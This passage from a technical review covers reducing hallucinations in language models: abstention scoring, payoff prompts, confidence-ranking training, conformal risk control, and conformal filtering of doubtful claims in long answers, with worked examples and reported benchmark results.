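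*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how much the scoring can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, it averages −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05. When the instructions set no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

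They then tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answers twice and abstains if its two answers are inconsistent. The table gives average scores without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
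| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy for every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring penalizes errors, the check raises every model's score, whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty. Stating the penalty in the prompt also helps without the check, most of all for Grok 4. This suggests that the models adjust to the penalty.

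They don't adjust enough, though. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment also doesn't show that benchmark scoring caused the guessing. That part of the argument depends on developers choosing training methods by their benchmark scores, which is plausible but hard to test from outside.

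### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, tested on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, abstained more when it was less confident, even without being given a threshold. Confidence, measured from rescaled token probabilities, predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty and other alternatives did. An operator could try asking for a different threshold in the prompt.

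Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, prompted the model to give a confidence with each answer, told it the payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"), and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, or $p > 0.7$.

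The I-CALM paper tested its prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects. For comparison, it ranked answers by stated confidence and accepted the highest-ranked ones, keeping the same share as I-CALM did.

| Model | No instructions: answered / wrong | I-CALM: answered / wrong | Confidence threshold: wrong at the same answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% / 53.3% | 56.4% / 35.5% | 32.3% |
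| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% / 44.4% | 70.6% / 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% / 68.3% | 44.7% / 51.5% | 57.1% |

The prompt reduced errors for all three models. But a model with well-calibrated confidence that answered only when it was more than 70% confident would get less than 30% of its answers wrong, and all three models had higher error rates than that. The payoffs therefore make a model more cautious but don't bring its error rate down to the level the threshold implies.

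Simply telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had a less predictable effect. It reduced the answer rate to 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama.

To measure how well the models chose when to abstain, Zong and colleagues made them guess after each abstention, then subtracted the share of right answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. On this measure, I-CALM beat the best threshold on stated confidence at the same answer rate by an average of 28.7%. Most of that gain came from Llama, the oldest and weakest model, which improved by 78%. Gemini improved by 16%, and GPT-5 mini did 8% worse.

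All three parts of the prompt contributed. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%, got 26% of those wrong, and withheld many right answers.

The models' choices to answer or abstain didn't follow from an expected-score calculation. They depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors, even though a penalty of 100 points would make answering worthwhile only above 99.4% confidence. An operator should therefore measure the effect of any payoffs on labelled questions rather than rely on the threshold the payoffs imply.

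### Training a model to rank its answers

Damani and colleagues' RLCR method uses a calibration reward to train a model to state accurate confidence values. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead directly reward the ranking of answers by confidence. They train the model to minimize the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all answer rates.

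The area under the risk-coverage curve for five answers is the average of five error rates: the rate for the most confident answer, for the top two, and so on up to all five. The most confident answer is included in every rate, so an error there adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.28 to their sum, while an error in the least confident answer adds only 1/5.

The training method, called *reinforcement learning for selection reward* (RLSR), uses these numbers as rewards. It pools 1,536 answers at a time and ranks them by stated confidence. Each rank has a weight, which is added to the reward if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong. The weights are largest at the top of the ranking, so answers there affect the reward most.

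Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with each method.

| Training | HotpotQA: area | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: accuracy of top 10% | Other question sets: area | Other question sets: accuracy of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 | 59.1% |
| Correctness reward | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 | 52.6% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 | 53.5% |
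| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 | 62.0% |

On HotpotQA, RLSR ranked answers clearly better than RLCR, although its calibration error was almost five times as high. An operator who only needs a threshold would prefer RLSR, while one who shows users the confidence scores would prefer RLCR. On the other question sets, the gain over the untrained model was small. Even after RLSR, about a third of the most confident tenth of HotpotQA answers were wrong, which is far too many for most uses.

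A test on medical exam questions shows how few questions such a system may be able to answer. The models had trained on HotpotQA and got 57% to 59% of the medical questions right. Luo and colleagues set a target of 75% accuracy and chose each threshold on 1,272 validation questions. By the minimum-abstention formula, a perfect signal could answer about 77% of the questions and still meet the target. The RLSR model answered 3.0%, with 78.9% accuracy on both the validation and the test questions. The RLCR model answered 1.7% of the validation questions with 81.0% accuracy, but its accuracy on the test questions was 72.2%, below the target.

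These percentages come from very few answers. RLCR got 17 of 21 right on the validation questions and 13 of 18 on the test questions, so chance could explain the drop. RLSR got 30 of 38 right on validation. Under Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound with $\delta = 0.1$, the error rate could be as high as 35% for the RLCR threshold and 32% for the RLSR one, even without a correction for trying several thresholds. Neither threshold would have met the 25% limit. At RLSR's observed accuracy, passing would take roughly 220 accepted answers. Since the model accepts only 3% of questions, the operator would have to label more than 7,000 questions.

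## Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method bounds selective risk, but an operator may have to label thousands of questions before any threshold meets the bound. *Conformal* methods often need far fewer labels because their basic versions guarantee less. These versions bound an average error rate, measured as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer.

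### Exchangeability

A sequence of cases is *exchangeable* if its joint probability is the same in every order. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, write this as

$$P(Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = P(Z_{\pi_1}, \dots, Z_{\pi_n}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi$$

Each $Z$ is a question and its correct answer. Suppose a company shuffles 501 questions from one day's log, labels the first 500 and treats the last as the new case. Every question had the same chance of ending up last, so the company can use the labelled questions to judge what to expect from the new one.

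Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but cases can be exchangeable without being independent. For example, each card dealt from a shuffled deck changes the odds for the next one, yet every order of the cards is equally likely.

Exchangeability also has to hold for the model's answers, which may be random. Chen and Li (2026) prove in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* that it does if the system generates and scores every answer by the same procedure, independently for each question. The operator has to fix the model, the prompt and the score without using the calibration data. If the new questions come from a different source, or the model changes, the cases are generally no longer exchangeable.

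### Prediction sets from ranks

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing *conformal prediction* in the late 1990s. It gives a *prediction set*, a list of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the *coverage*, such as 90%. The common version, *split conformal prediction*, uses a calibration set kept apart from the model's training data.

Conformal prediction needs a *nonconformity score* $s(x, y)$, which is high when $y$ looks like a poor answer to question $x$. For a multiple-choice question, an option's score can be 1 minus the probability the model gives it.

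Take the score of the right answer for each of $n$ calibration questions, and imagine doing the same for the new question. Since the $n+1$ cases are exchangeable, their scores are too. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so the chance that it is among the $k$ smallest is $k/(n+1)$. For coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, choose

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

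where the brackets mean rounding up. Let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest calibration score. The new score is at most $\hat q$ exactly when it is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$, which gives

$$P\bigl(s(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) \le \hat q\bigr) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

The right answer to the new question is unknown, so the system scores every option and keeps those that score at most $\hat q$. This set contains the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

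Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and the target is 90% coverage. Then $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. These are the sets for three new questions:

| A | B | C | D | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | A |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 | A, B |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 | A, B, C, D |

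The derivation doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, or even sensible. If they are poor, the prediction sets are larger but the coverage is the same.

If a system abstains unless the set contains exactly one option, the 90% coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the answers it gives. Suppose 50 of 100 questions have a one-option set, and 8 of these sets are wrong. The other 50 have larger sets, and 2 of them miss the right answer. Coverage is 90%, as intended, but 8 of the 50 answers the system gives, or 16%, are wrong.

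### From sets to losses

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from missed answers to other kinds of *loss*, where a loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. The loss must have a known maximum $B$ and must never rise as the threshold $\lambda$ rises.

For a system that can abstain, a loss that counts wrong answers meets these conditions. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if the system answers question $i$ incorrectly at threshold $\lambda$, and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. The loss is at most 1, and it can't rise as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold can only turn answers into abstentions.

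*Conformal risk control* chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \cdots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra $B$ treats the new question as if it had the worst possible loss. With the chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$, the expected loss on the new question is at most the target:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\bigr] \le \alpha$$

The proof uses the lowest threshold $\lambda'$ at which the average loss over all $n+1$ questions, including the new one, is at most $\alpha$. The operator can't compute this threshold in practice, because that would require knowing the right answer to the new question. The threshold doesn't depend on the order of the questions, so by exchangeability the new question's loss at $\lambda'$ is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ losses. Since their average is at most $\alpha$, so is the new question's expected loss.

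The operator doesn't know the new loss and assumes it is $B$. This assumption can only make the threshold stricter, so $\hat\lambda$ is at least as high as $\lambda'$. Since the loss never increases as the threshold rises, the expected loss at $\hat\lambda$ is also at most $\alpha$.

The same rule gives split conformal prediction if the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise. The loss can also be a fraction, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a program fails to mark. Related methods filter doubtful claims out of long answers.

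### A 5% target and 9.6% wrong answers

Suppose an operator has 500 labelled questions and wants a risk of at most 5%. The rule allows $w$ wrong answers on the calibration set if

$$\frac{w + 1}{501} \le 0.05$$

so $w$ can be at most 24. The operator lowers the threshold until accepting any more answers would let in a 25th error.

Suppose the system answers 250 of the 500 questions at this threshold, 24 of them wrongly. The overall risk on the calibration set is 24/500, or 4.8%, and the selective risk is 24/250, or 9.6%. The two are linked by

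$$\text{overall risk} = \text{selective risk} \times \text{answer rate}$$

Conformal risk control bounds only the overall risk. If the system answered just 100 questions and got the same 24 wrong, it would still meet the 5% target with 24% of its answers wrong.

A system can meet the target even with a score that contains no information. Suppose a model gets 24% of all questions wrong, and each answer is given a random number as its confidence. The method would pick a threshold that accepts about 21% of the answers. The overall risk would be about 5%, but 24% of the answers given would still be wrong. The number of errors would fall only because the system answers fewer questions.

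Overall risk makes sense for an operator who counts harm per question received, for example because each wrong answer leads to a complaint that someone has to handle. A person deciding whether to trust an answer needs the selective risk. Papers often call the quantity they bound the error rate or hallucination rate, so readers have to check whether the denominator includes abstentions.

The proof doesn't work for selective risk, because selective risk can rise with the threshold. In the example, a slightly higher threshold that removed one right answer would raise selective risk from 24/250 to 24/249. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that when a loss can rise, the rule may fail by almost any amount, up to the maximum loss. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one. This restores the guarantee but is useful only if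 the loss falls almost steadily. Two newer papers, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), extend the theory to losses that can rise.

### Small samples and coarse scores

The correction for the unseen question matters most when there are few labels. Even with no errors, the rule requires $1/(n+1) \le \alpha$, so a 5% target needs at least 19 labelled questions and a 1% target needs at least 99. With fewer, the system has to abstain on every question.

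Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$ when cases are independent and the loss has zero probability of jumping at any fixed threshold. In the example, with 500 labels, this lower bound is 4.6%, so the correction leaves little of the 5% allowance unused, provided the model makes enough errors to use it up.

Coarse scores can leave much more of the allowed error unused. If the score is the number of matching answers among ten, lowering the threshold by one step might raise errors from 15 to 40. The operator then has to stop at 15, although the rule would allow 24.

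### What the guarantee averages over

The expected loss is an average over both new questions and possible calibration sets, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes. An operator usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months. The calibration set is then fixed, and the threshold's expected loss on new questions may be higher or lower than that average.

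Suppose the 500 questions are independent draws, the scores have no ties, and the model makes plenty of errors. The true overall risk at the chosen threshold then follows a beta distribution with mean 4.99% and standard deviation about 1 percentage point. About 47% of calibration sets would give a threshold whose true risk is above 5%, and about 3% would give one above 7%.

Experiments show a similar spread. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested their method on finding growths in medical images, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10% missed pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share of missed pixels averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Part of that spread comes from the test images, which also changed with each split.

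The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so the method allows a much higher error rate on some topics than on others. Suppose four fifths of the questions are about one topic and the rest are about another. A system with an overall risk of 5% could give wrong answers to 1.25% of the questions on the first topic and 20% of those on the second. A user who asks only about the second topic would see four times the target error rate.

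### Learn then Test

An operator who calibrates only once may prefer a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, define one with two numbers, a risk limit $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$:

$$P\bigl(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $R(\lambda)$ is the true risk at threshold $\lambda$, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines as the expected loss on a new case. The outer probability is only over the draw of the calibration set. With $\delta = 0.1$, at least 90% of calibration sets yield either a threshold whose true risk meets the limit or no threshold.

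The method runs a hypothesis test on each candidate threshold. The null hypothesis is that the threshold's true risk is above $\alpha$, and the method accepts the threshold only if the calibration data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. The loss doesn't have to fall as the threshold rises, so the method can bound selective risk directly. However, it assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

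For selective risk, the test uses only the questions the system would answer. The p-value is Geifman and El-Yaniv's binomial sum with $\alpha$ in place of $b$, which is the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer if the true rate were $\alpha$. With 24 errors in 250 answers and a limit of 10%, the p-value is about 0.47. A threshold with a true selective risk of 10% would do this well almost half the time, so the observed 9.6% is very weak evidence that the limit holds. The 90% upper confidence bound on the selective risk is 12.4%, which is above the limit.

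When the target is overall risk, higher confidence also requires the system to abstain more often. For 500 questions and a 5% limit, the exact test with 90% confidence allows at most 18 wrong answers, while conformal risk control allows up to 24.

### Two intervals for the same data

An operator can run the same test by checking whether an upper confidence limit for the error rate is below the target. *COIN* (2025), a method for selective question answering, offers two such limits. One is the exact binomial limit that Geifman and El-Yaniv use, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit. The other comes from Hoeffding's inequality and adds a fixed margin to the observed rate $\hat r$ among $m$ answers:

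$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 250 answers and 90% confidence, the margin is 6.8 percentage points. The two limits can be very far apart:

| Errors in 250 answers | Observed rate | Exact limit | Hoeffding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| 24 | 9.6% | 12.4% | 16.4% |

The exact limit for zero errors is the error rate $b$ at which 250 right answers in a row have a probability of 10%, so $(1-b)^{250} = 0.1$. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit because it has to hold for any loss between 0 and 1, however much the loss varies. It doesn't get tighter when the loss is nearly always 0 and therefore varies very little.

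*COIN* recommends the Hoeffding limit when there are many thresholds to check, because it is quicker to compute. That seems a poor trade for a language model system. Computing an exact limit takes far less time than generating one answer, while the looser Hoeffding limit could make the system decline a large share of its questions for as long as it runs.

### Why searching for a threshold needs a correction

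Each limit in the table applies to one threshold fixed in advance. A threshold whose true risk is just above the limit has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck. With 20 such thresholds and independent results, the chance that at least one passed would be $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Real thresholds share most of their accepted answers, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 10%.

Dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, as we did earlier for five thresholds, is called the *Bonferroni correction*. It can require much more data. To certify a selective risk of at most 10% with 90% confidence, a single threshold needs at least 22 accepted answers without any errors. Chen and Li calculate that with ten thresholds, each needs at least 44.

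Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues recommend *fixed sequence testing* when the risk is likely to fall as the threshold rises. The operator chooses the order before seeing the labels, usually from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, then tests each one with the full $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence, which has probability at most $\delta$ however many thresholds there are.

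Fixed sequence testing would help in the earlier example with 1,000 calibration questions and a 10% limit on selective risk, where only the strictest threshold passed. The next threshold, with 30 errors in 400 answers, has a p-value of about 0.05. That is too high for the correction for five tests, which requires at most 0.02, but low enough for fixed sequence testing, which requires at most 0.1. Both thresholds then pass, so the system can answer 40% of the questions instead of 20%. The third threshold, with 60 errors in 600 answers, fails under either method.

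Testing stops immediately if the first threshold in the sequence accepts too few answers. With only ten accepted answers, the p-value for a 10% error limit is at least 0.35, even if all ten are right. In their image-recognition experiment, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 cases.

Conformal risk control needs no such correction for searching over thresholds because its proof already covers the rule that picks the threshold, but the proof requires that the loss never rise as the threshold increases.

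### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to sample agreement. An early Gemini Pro model wrote one answer at temperature 0 and ten more at temperature 0.9. Given the question, the same model then rated the first answer's similarity to each of the others from 0 to 10. The confidence score, called the *match count*, is the number of those ten answers with a high enough rating. The system gives the first answer if the match count reaches the threshold and otherwise responds "I don't know".

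To use less compute, one can ask the model in a single request how many of the ten answers agree with the first, then compute an expected count from the probabilities of the possible replies. This score can take any value between 0 and 10, which allows a finer choice of threshold, but computing it requires token probabilities.

They tested these scores on 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, which often led to long answers. The table shows the results with 3,200 calibration questions and a target overall risk of 10%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

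| Score | Questions declined | Overall risk | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match count | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Expected match count | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Log-probability of the answer | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

All three scores met the target, but with log-probability the system declined almost twice as many questions, and more than 10% of the answers it gave were wrong. On trivia questions, which have short answers, log-probability did about as well as the match counts.

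With 15 calibration questions, conformal risk control with the expected match count declined 49.5% of the questions on average, while choosing the threshold without the correction declined 18.2%. They differed because one error in 15 is below 10%, but the corrected rule allows no errors. With a few hundred labels, the two approaches gave similar results.

The guarantee applies to errors as the calibration labels define them. For these puzzles, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the model's similarity rating to decide whether an answer matched the reference, and checked 100 cases by hand. The similarity rating made four mistakes with the best cut-off, compared with 45 for a common word-overlap measure. They calculate that the measured error rate could then be up to 5 percentage points below the true rate on average, so a 10% target for measured errors becomes a 15% limit on true errors.

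### Tests on mathematics and general questions

In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) tested conformal risk control on calibration and test questions drawn at random from the same benchmark, so its assumptions should have held. The model solved each problem 16 times, and a separate reward model rated each solution. Solutions with higher ratings got more weight in a vote on the final answer. The confidence score was the winning answer's share of the weighted votes, and the researchers used 200 labelled problems to set the threshold.

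On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model using a weighted vote got 90.1% of its answers right while declining fewer than 5% of the problems. An ordinary majority vote got 82% right. Most of this gain came from the weighting. In a closely matching run, the weighted vote got 87.3% right while answering every problem, so declining the least certain ones added only about 3 points.

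The benefit of abstention looks quite different on harder tests. The table gives averages over 20 random splits, with a target overall risk of 10%. MATH and MATH-Hard contain competition problems. The last column is calculated from the accuracy of the answers given.

| Model and test | Questions answered | Overall risk | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
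| Qwen3 8B, MATH-Hard | 54.8% | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, MATH | 50.1% | 9.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, MATH | 31.5% | 9.8% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, HotpotQA | 27.0% | 9.1% | 33.2% |

Overall risk is just below the target in every row, as the theory predicts, but the share of given answers that are wrong ranges from a tenth to a third. Judged by overall risk alone, the five systems would seem about equally reliable.

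When the target was 5%, the system using unweighted votes declined practically every question in three of the ten combinations of model and test. In those three, all 16 solutions must have agreed on a wrong answer for more than 5% of the questions, so even the strictest usable threshold allowed too many errors. With weighted votes, the system could answer some questions, though often only a few.

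Gu and colleagues also varied the number of calibration problems for one model on GSM8K. The average overall risk stayed between 9.4% and 10.2%, but its standard deviation across splits fell from 4.0 points with 50 problems to 1.1 points with 500.

### How often selective risk can be certified

Chen and Li compared the two kinds of guarantee on the same answers, using Qwen models with a strict token limit. They scored each answer by the average negative log-probability of its least likely tenth of tokens. For an overall risk of 6.5% with 300 calibration problems, the rule allows at most 18 wrong answers.

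On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the 8-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers to 30.3% of the test problems before calibration. After calibration, it gave wrong answers to 5.8% and right answers to 16.7%, so about 26% of the answers it gave were wrong even though the overall risk was below the target. Across 36 combinations of model, token limit and target, the overall risk on the test problems met the target in 28. The other eight don't contradict the theory, because the guarantee applies to the average over many calibration and test sets.

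They then used Learn then Test to look for thresholds with a guaranteed selective risk, in 72 combinations of model, token limit and target. They found one in 49 of the 72 on an easier set of mathematics problems, but in only three on Omni-MATH, all with a selective risk limit of 30%. For most of these systems, 300 labels were enough to limit the number of wrong answers per question asked, but not to show that the answers given were reliable.

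## Guarantees for long answers: removing doubtful claims

A ten-sentence biography may contain a single wrong date. If the system abstains because of that date, the reader also loses the true claims. The system could instead delete the doubtful claims and return the rest. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) showed how to do this so that a chosen share of answers, such as 80%, contain no false claims, a method they call *conformal factuality*.

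### From five claims to a threshold

A language model first splits each calibration answer into short claims that a person can check separately. A scorer gives each claim a confidence score, and someone labels each claim true or false. The score that worked best for Mohri and Hashimoto is a form of sample agreement, in which GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question and the system counts how many contain the claim.

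Suppose an answer about a minor painter splits into these five claims:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| He was a painter | 0.95 | yes |
| He was born in 1841 | 0.80 | yes |
| He studied in Munich | 0.65 | no |
| He exhibited in Paris | 0.40 | yes |
| He died in 1902 | 0.20 | no |

The filter keeps the claims that score above a threshold. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. Here it is 0.65, the score of the highest-scoring false claim. The true claim about Paris is lost too, because it scored lower than a false one. In symbols, the safe threshold for answer $i$ is

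$$r_i = \max\{\,s(c) : c \text{ is a false claim in answer } i\,\}$$

and it is zero if the answer has no false claims.

The method sorts the safe thresholds of the $n$ calibration answers and takes the one at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. By the same rank argument as for prediction sets, a new answer's safe threshold is at or below this value with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it is, the filter removes every false claim in the answer.

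With 50 calibration answers and a target of 80%, $k$ is 41. If the 41st smallest safe threshold is 0.72 and a new answer has claims scoring 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, the method keeps only the first two. A language model then merges those two into readable text.

As with prediction sets, the guarantee holds even when the score is poor; a poor score only means that more claims are removed. The guarantee is also strict, because one false claim makes the whole answer count as false.

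### What the first experiments kept

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 inputs from each of three datasets: biographies (FActScore), questions people had typed into Google (Natural Questions) and competition mathematics (MATH). They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers.

Of the original biographies, 25% to 30% were free of false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. On the Google questions and the mathematics, 75% to 78% of GPT-4's original answers were free of false claims. The filter raised these figures by roughly 15 points, removing about a quarter of the claims on the Google questions and about a tenth in mathematics.

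The filtered answers varied in usefulness. The filter reduced a list of several people called John Estes, which contained mistakes, to two correct sentences about the blues singer. It cut a biography of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera down to a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. In a problem that asked for the sum of three powers of $i$, it removed the one power GPT-4 had got wrong and left the sum unfinished.

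Across 1,000 random splits of the data into two halves, average factuality was very close to the target, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from the small size of the test half, since each half had only 25 answers.

### Changing the promise

The guarantee holds on average across questions, and meeting it can require deleting most of an answer. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses both problems.

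In one study, GPT-3.5 wrote biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold for everyone, the filtered biographies met the target more often for some people than for others, depending on how many views the person's page received. The study's method lets the threshold vary with features of the question, so that the target holds within each group the operator defines in advance. With this method, the filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. If the groups don't overlap, the method is much like calibrating each group separately. The operator has to define groups because no method can guarantee a useful result for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data.

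The guaranteed probability can also vary between answers instead of staying fixed at 90%. The system estimates the highest probability at which it can keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that probability with the answer. For a question about how often people need the shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it.

The reported probability is a calibrated confidence score for the filtered answer. On medical questions, the reported values ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the actual rates of error-free answers. The reader gets a longer answer and an accurate estimate of its reliability, but a 63% chance that medical advice is free of errors gives little assurance.

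Another option is to keep the same guarantee and improve the score. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four existing scores to keep as many claims as possible. At a 90% target, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

For the biographies, where the scores tracked the truth less closely, they relaxed the guarantee further, allowing up to three false claims per answer. This may be acceptable for a list of holiday suggestions, one of their examples of a task where errors do little harm. But a reader of such a biography doesn't know which claims, if any, are false.

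### Steps that depend on each other

Deleting a claim from a mathematical solution can make the next step meaningless, whereas deleting one from a biography usually leaves the rest readable. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the filter deletes the second of two expressions for a slope but keeps the following step, which begins "Setting these equal".

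One filtering method uses GPT-4o to draw a graph of which steps in a solution rely on which earlier ones, and keeps a step only if it also keeps everything that step relies on. A solution counts as correct only if each remaining step follows from the question, accepted facts and the steps before it. On problems from MATH, 90% of the filtered solutions met this stricter standard, and the filter kept close to 80% of the steps.

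Even so, only 64% of the error-free solutions at that target included a correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing the graph for long solutions.

### Empty answers that count as true

An answer with no claims has no false claims, so it satisfies the guarantee. The proof depends on this, because it ensures that every calibration answer has a safe threshold, even if that threshold removes every claim. Prediction sets for free text can have a similar loophole. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* that a set containing the label "everything else" is sure to cover the right answer but gives the user no information.

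Suppose that, out of 100 filtered answers, 30 are empty, 20 contain a false claim and 50 contain only true claims. The system meets an 80% target because empty answers count as free of false claims, but 20 of the 70 answers with any content, or 29%, contain a false claim. Overall risk and selective risk differ in the same way.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied this problem in systems that use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), where the model receives reference documents along with the question. They assumed perfect retrieval, so the reference always contained enough information to answer. The reference was the person's Wikipedia page for 601 biographies, a passage containing the answer for about 1,000 Google questions, and background knowledge written by GPT-5-nano for about 1,000 competition problems.

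The study covered 13 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, with 135 million to 117 billion parameters. GPT-5-nano split the answers into claims, labelled them, and merged those that remained after filtering. Each claim's score came either from a language model asked to rate it or from a much smaller language-inference model that checked whether the reference implied it.

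They added several measures to the usual factuality rate. The *non-empty rate* is the share of answers with at least one claim left. They also measured the factuality rate among those answers alone. *Sufficient correctness* is the share of answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question.

At strict targets, the filter removed many true claims with every scorer tested. It left many answers empty or too thin to be useful, even though the reference had contained what the model needed. These answers still counted as factual. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also warns that a valid filter may keep too few claims to be useful in practice.

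Using a larger model to score claims didn't reliably help. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. On the biographies, the best language-inference model matched or beat the language models' ratings, with about a thirtieth of the computation that gpt-oss-20b needs for the same amount of text. On mathematics, the language models' ratings kept more true claims. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no ones, and averaging several ratings of the same claim helped.

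### A threshold from another model's answers

Chen and colleagues then tested thresholds calibrated on answers from a different model. They set the thresholds on the 50 labelled GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected for each dataset, and applied them to answers from small Qwen3, Llama and SmolLM2 models. For comparison, they also set thresholds on 50 examples from the same model as the test answers.

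With the GPT-4 examples, factuality often fell below the target, especially when the target was strict. For Qwen3 4B, the drop was largest on mathematics. Some of the language-inference scorers still met the target for this model, but only by deleting many more true claims. They did worse when the researchers switched to Llama.

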